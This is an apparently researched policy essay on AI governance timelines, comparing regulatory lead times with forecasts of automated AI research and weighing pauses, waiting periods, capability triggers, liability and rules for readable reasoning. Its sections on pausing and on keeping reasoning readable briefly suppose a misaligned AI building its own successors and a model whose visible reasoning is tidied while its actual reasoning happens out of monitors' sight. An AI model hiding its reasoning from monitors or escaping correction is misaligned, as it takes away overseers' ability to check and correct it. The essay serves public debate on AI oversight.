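The table measures time from December 2026 to the middle of the year in which the capability arrives, whether that is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) or agents that can complete multi-year projects. The lead times are rough, and several are based on how long similar measures took in the past.

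| Measure | Lead time | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company rule or disclosure | days to months | in time | in time | in time |
| Narrow statute | 1 to 2 years | too late | in time if it passes quickly | in time |
| International agreement | 3 months to 5 years | only as an emergency deal | only if unusually quick | possible |
| Most company safety practices | over 2 years | too late | too late | in time |
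| Broad regulatory system | over 4 years | too late | too late | probably too late |
| Mature tools for reading a model's internals | 3 to 8 more years | too late | too late | only if research goes well |

A company can quickly change its own rules or drop them. Anthropic replaced its main safety policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

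California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026, about a year after legislators introduced it and nearly two years after they introduced an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The EU AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021.

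Treaties vary most in how long they take. The final talks on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force within three months, but that speed depended on negotiations that had been under way since 1958.

The two-year figure comes from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) by Clymer, Duan and colleagues, who include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions. They also expect protecting AI software from the most capable attackers to take years. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei bet that tools for reading a model's internals would be able to reliably diagnose models within five to ten years.

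A measure that comes too late for the first company to reach SAR may still be in time for the others. Governments can also move faster in a crisis, as the US Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that fast progress could push decision-makers into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. That is a reason to draft good laws early, even if Congress won't pass them yet.

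### The case for pausing soon

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development if SAR is coming in 2027. They believe companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). If a misaligned SAR built its own successors, people would be in a very bad position to correct the problem. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

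In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down alone wouldn't be enough.

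This plan accounts for the lead times. If SAR would otherwise arrive in mid-2027, almost none of the measures in the table can be ready unless someone delays it. But the plan also depends on an international agreement, which is one of the slowest measures, and every month of talks would use up some of the American lead. If SAR would not have arrived before the 2030s anyway, the pause would also have delayed useful research for much less benefit.

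More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a less drastic request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, so a person who doubts the 2027 forecasts can still support the effort. The test ban also suggests that most of the time goes into this kind of groundwork.

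### What would a 60- to 90-day wait achieve?

Amodei wants AI development to slow down without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

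He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

His most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

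Lifland supports the idea but estimates that a wait of this length would delay SAR by only about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by three and a half to five. These estimates are generous because they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay is short because the company continues its research with older models during the wait and loses only the extra help that the new one would have given.

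Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it throughout would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, but because research continued, he estimates that this causes a delay of only two or three days, or slightly more.

A two-month delay would give outsiders time to examine a model before it shaped the next one, though it wouldn't get a one-year statute ready for mid-2027. METR's team spent 78 days at Anthropic for its autumn assessment, which would just fit into a 90-day wait. A wait that an agency can lengthen would also be useful to have in place if the evidence got worse.

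Amodei and Lifland both think AI is advancing very fast, so they disagree mostly about safety. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Lifland doubts that companies are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the safety research.

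On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove that their safeguards work before each step. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that the companies had made similar appeals in September. Only a voluntary accord at the White House followed, and after eleven weeks there were no new laws. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

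### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but smaller rivals can't. He argues that the costs are fixed, so a large lab with a single family of models can absorb them, while businesses that run many small custom models can't. If assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, for example, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with $30 million in revenue might close.

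The obvious reply to Sacks's example is to exempt small developers. Amodei's proposals mostly concern frontier companies, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption deals with most of the example, but it leaves out smaller models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models.

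Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Anthropic's position but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf sees those interests as a reason for regulators to police the industry rather than let it police itself.

Sacks prefers product liability to requiring companies to get approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe has chosen something similar, and its strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability has an advantage when the dates are disputed, because a court can award damages even if nobody forecast when AI would become dangerous.

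Liability works best for harms that are limited and come one at a time, so that companies can learn from each case. It does much less about an AI researcher used only inside a company, since nobody has bought a product. After a catastrophe, the damages might also exceed everything the company owned. Sacks may not find this a serious objection, because he thinks the fears are exaggerated. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said they were "becoming a panic".

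### What if the near dates pass?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, make the best case for measures that don't depend on a near date. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour improving society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong, which they call resilience, through measures such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They worry that tight control over who may build AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave everyone more exposed if one of them failed.

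Resilience helps with ordinary accidents and misuse no matter when a SAR arrives. It helps less if one arrives in 2027 and goes wrong, because many resilience measures take years to build and assume that people can recover from the first failure.

Both sides support transparency. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The early transparency laws don't focus on automated research. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the evidence behind METR's assessment, much of which the company redacted. A subpoena would take far less time than a new law and would help Congress judge whether a law was needed.

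A reasonable forecast can also look like a false alarm when a near date passes without the predicted event. The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves at least a one-in-three chance that 2028 begins without TED-AI. If that happens, the forecast could be dismissed as a false alarm, particularly because the group is known for a scenario called *AI 2027*.

In March 2023, an open letter asked companies to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They didn't, and people now use far more powerful models every day, which arguably makes the next request for a pause easier to dismiss. But most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, so waiting until there is no risk of a false alarm is also dangerous. I think advocates would do better to say which signs they expect to see before the danger arrives, and what should happen if those signs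 appear.

### Triggers instead of dates

People who disagree about dates can still agree on a rule that applies only once AI reaches a certain capability. Sceptics of early dates give up little by agreeing, because they don't expect the rule to take effect soon. Both sides do have to agree in advance on the threshold and on who will measure whether AI has reached it. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement.

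Anthropic adopted such a rule but dropped it in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

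*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change by pointing out that the policy had always allowed revisions if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is fair, but it means a single company's trigger is least dependable when competition is strongest.

The current policy still has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic (2026) reworded in April for clarity. In Cotra's summary, the July threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

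In early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. METR thinks even the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have met it.

The policy's wording supports each side in part. METR's estimate of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) uses a baseline that includes a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace, which could make the ratio smaller. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Given that wording, I think Cotra has the better argument.

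A trigger also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose the interval around METR's estimate keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises. A company that acted as soon as a doubling couldn't be ruled out would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waited until a doubling was nearly certain would act at about 2.5. The two companies would act at very different times on the same evidence, even though both had promised to act at "twice as fast".

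### Could a trigger fire in time?

Anthropic's experience suggests that a trigger can easily activate late. METR's review was published 113 days after the July models. At METR's usual doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 in that period, and at 1.9 times that pace it would triple.

Anthropic's August report caused some of the delay, because the public version left less doubt than the private one that the pace hadn't yet doubled. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight "either happens or doesn't" in the time before disclosure.

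The measurements were also weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to show further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, mentions this and an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety filters that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

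One remedy is to set the trigger well below the level that would be dangerous:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((measurement lag + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the danger begins when agents can complete one-year projects (2,000 hours), measurement takes four months and the response takes a year. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the response should be triggered when the horizon is measured at about 150 hours. If it doubles every 2.3 months, the threshold should be 16 hours. METR's latest estimate is about 40 hours, so at the faster pace the response should already have begun.

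An early trigger will often fire for models that turn out to be harmless, so a mild first response makes sense. For example, a company might have to let in outside reviewers at one level and limit the model's use in research only at a higher one.

Measures of what happens inside a company could give earlier warning than benchmarks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 of them. Companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they employ, how they use their computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of staff. They would find it harder to look back and count the AI errors that human reviewers missed.

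The measures are more useful together. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. The measures can't saturate the way a benchmark can, though a company could still choose flattering definitions.

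Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects endless disputes over whether a particular model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. An inspector could check a compute limit without judging the model, which avoids much of the measurement lag. The limit might prove too strict or too loose, but it would already be in force.

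Clymer and colleagues' thresholds show how quickly a warning can go out of date. They say AI has automated most research and engineering at a company when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Any speed-up well above twofold should meet that test. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, so the company has probably passed the threshold even if they are exaggerating a great deal. The safeguards were meant to be ready by then, but Clymer and colleagues published the paper in 2025 and estimated that most safety practices take more than two years.

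### Keeping reasoning readable

The dates for unreadable reasoning are even less certain than those for multi-year projects, because a new architecture could arrive at any time and make reasoning unreadable sooner than the trend suggests. But most of the proposed measures can be put in place quickly, so they don't depend much on the date.

The most direct advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In January 2026, it recommended that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. The preference would last until tools for reading a model's internals offered similar insight. It gave the example of turning down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It also called on companies to publish standard tests of monitorability.

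The Forum warned against training reasoning to "look nice". It didn't recommend making companies publish the reasoning, because public scrutiny might push them to tidy the text and make it less useful to monitors. A law requiring readable reasoning could have the same effect, since a company could comply by training its model to write pleasant explanations while the actual reasoning happened elsewhere. Rules about architecture or test results would be safer than rules about how the text reads.

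The Forum said other considerations could override its recommendations. OpenAI released Astra seven months later and showed restraint, reportedly limiting recurrence and publishing unflattering test results. But OpenAI alone decided how much restraint was enough, and the public learned of the reported design from a leak. A recommendation that applies only "all else equal" gives little protection, because a company would be tempted by a less readable design only when it performs better.

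Disclosure could make such choices visible without banning anything. Companies could publish two numbers, which cover different problems:

| | Opaque serial depth | No-CoT time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a company can know it | before training | after training |
| What it captures | how long hidden reasoning could get | how much the model can do without writing |
| What it misses | whether the model uses the depth, and drift into shorthand | shorthand and misleading text |
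| Main objection | may reveal details of the design | results vary with the test |

The objection about secrecy isn't very strong, because a company can give a range, as OpenAI did for Astra. Companies can also feasibly publish the no-CoT horizon, since Astra's system card already includes one. Neither number would show whether the text a model does write is legible or honest, so companies would still need to publish monitorability tests.

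### Does any law require readable reasoning?

No major AI law seems to require a model's reasoning to be readable or to limit how much of it can be hidden. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require those models to reason in text. The White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum's advice are voluntary.

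SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and California can fine them if they don't. If OpenAI put a limit on opaque depth into its framework, the limit would become legally enforceable, although OpenAI could later amend the framework and publish its reasons. A company could do this within weeks, without waiting for a new law or an agreement with its competitors.
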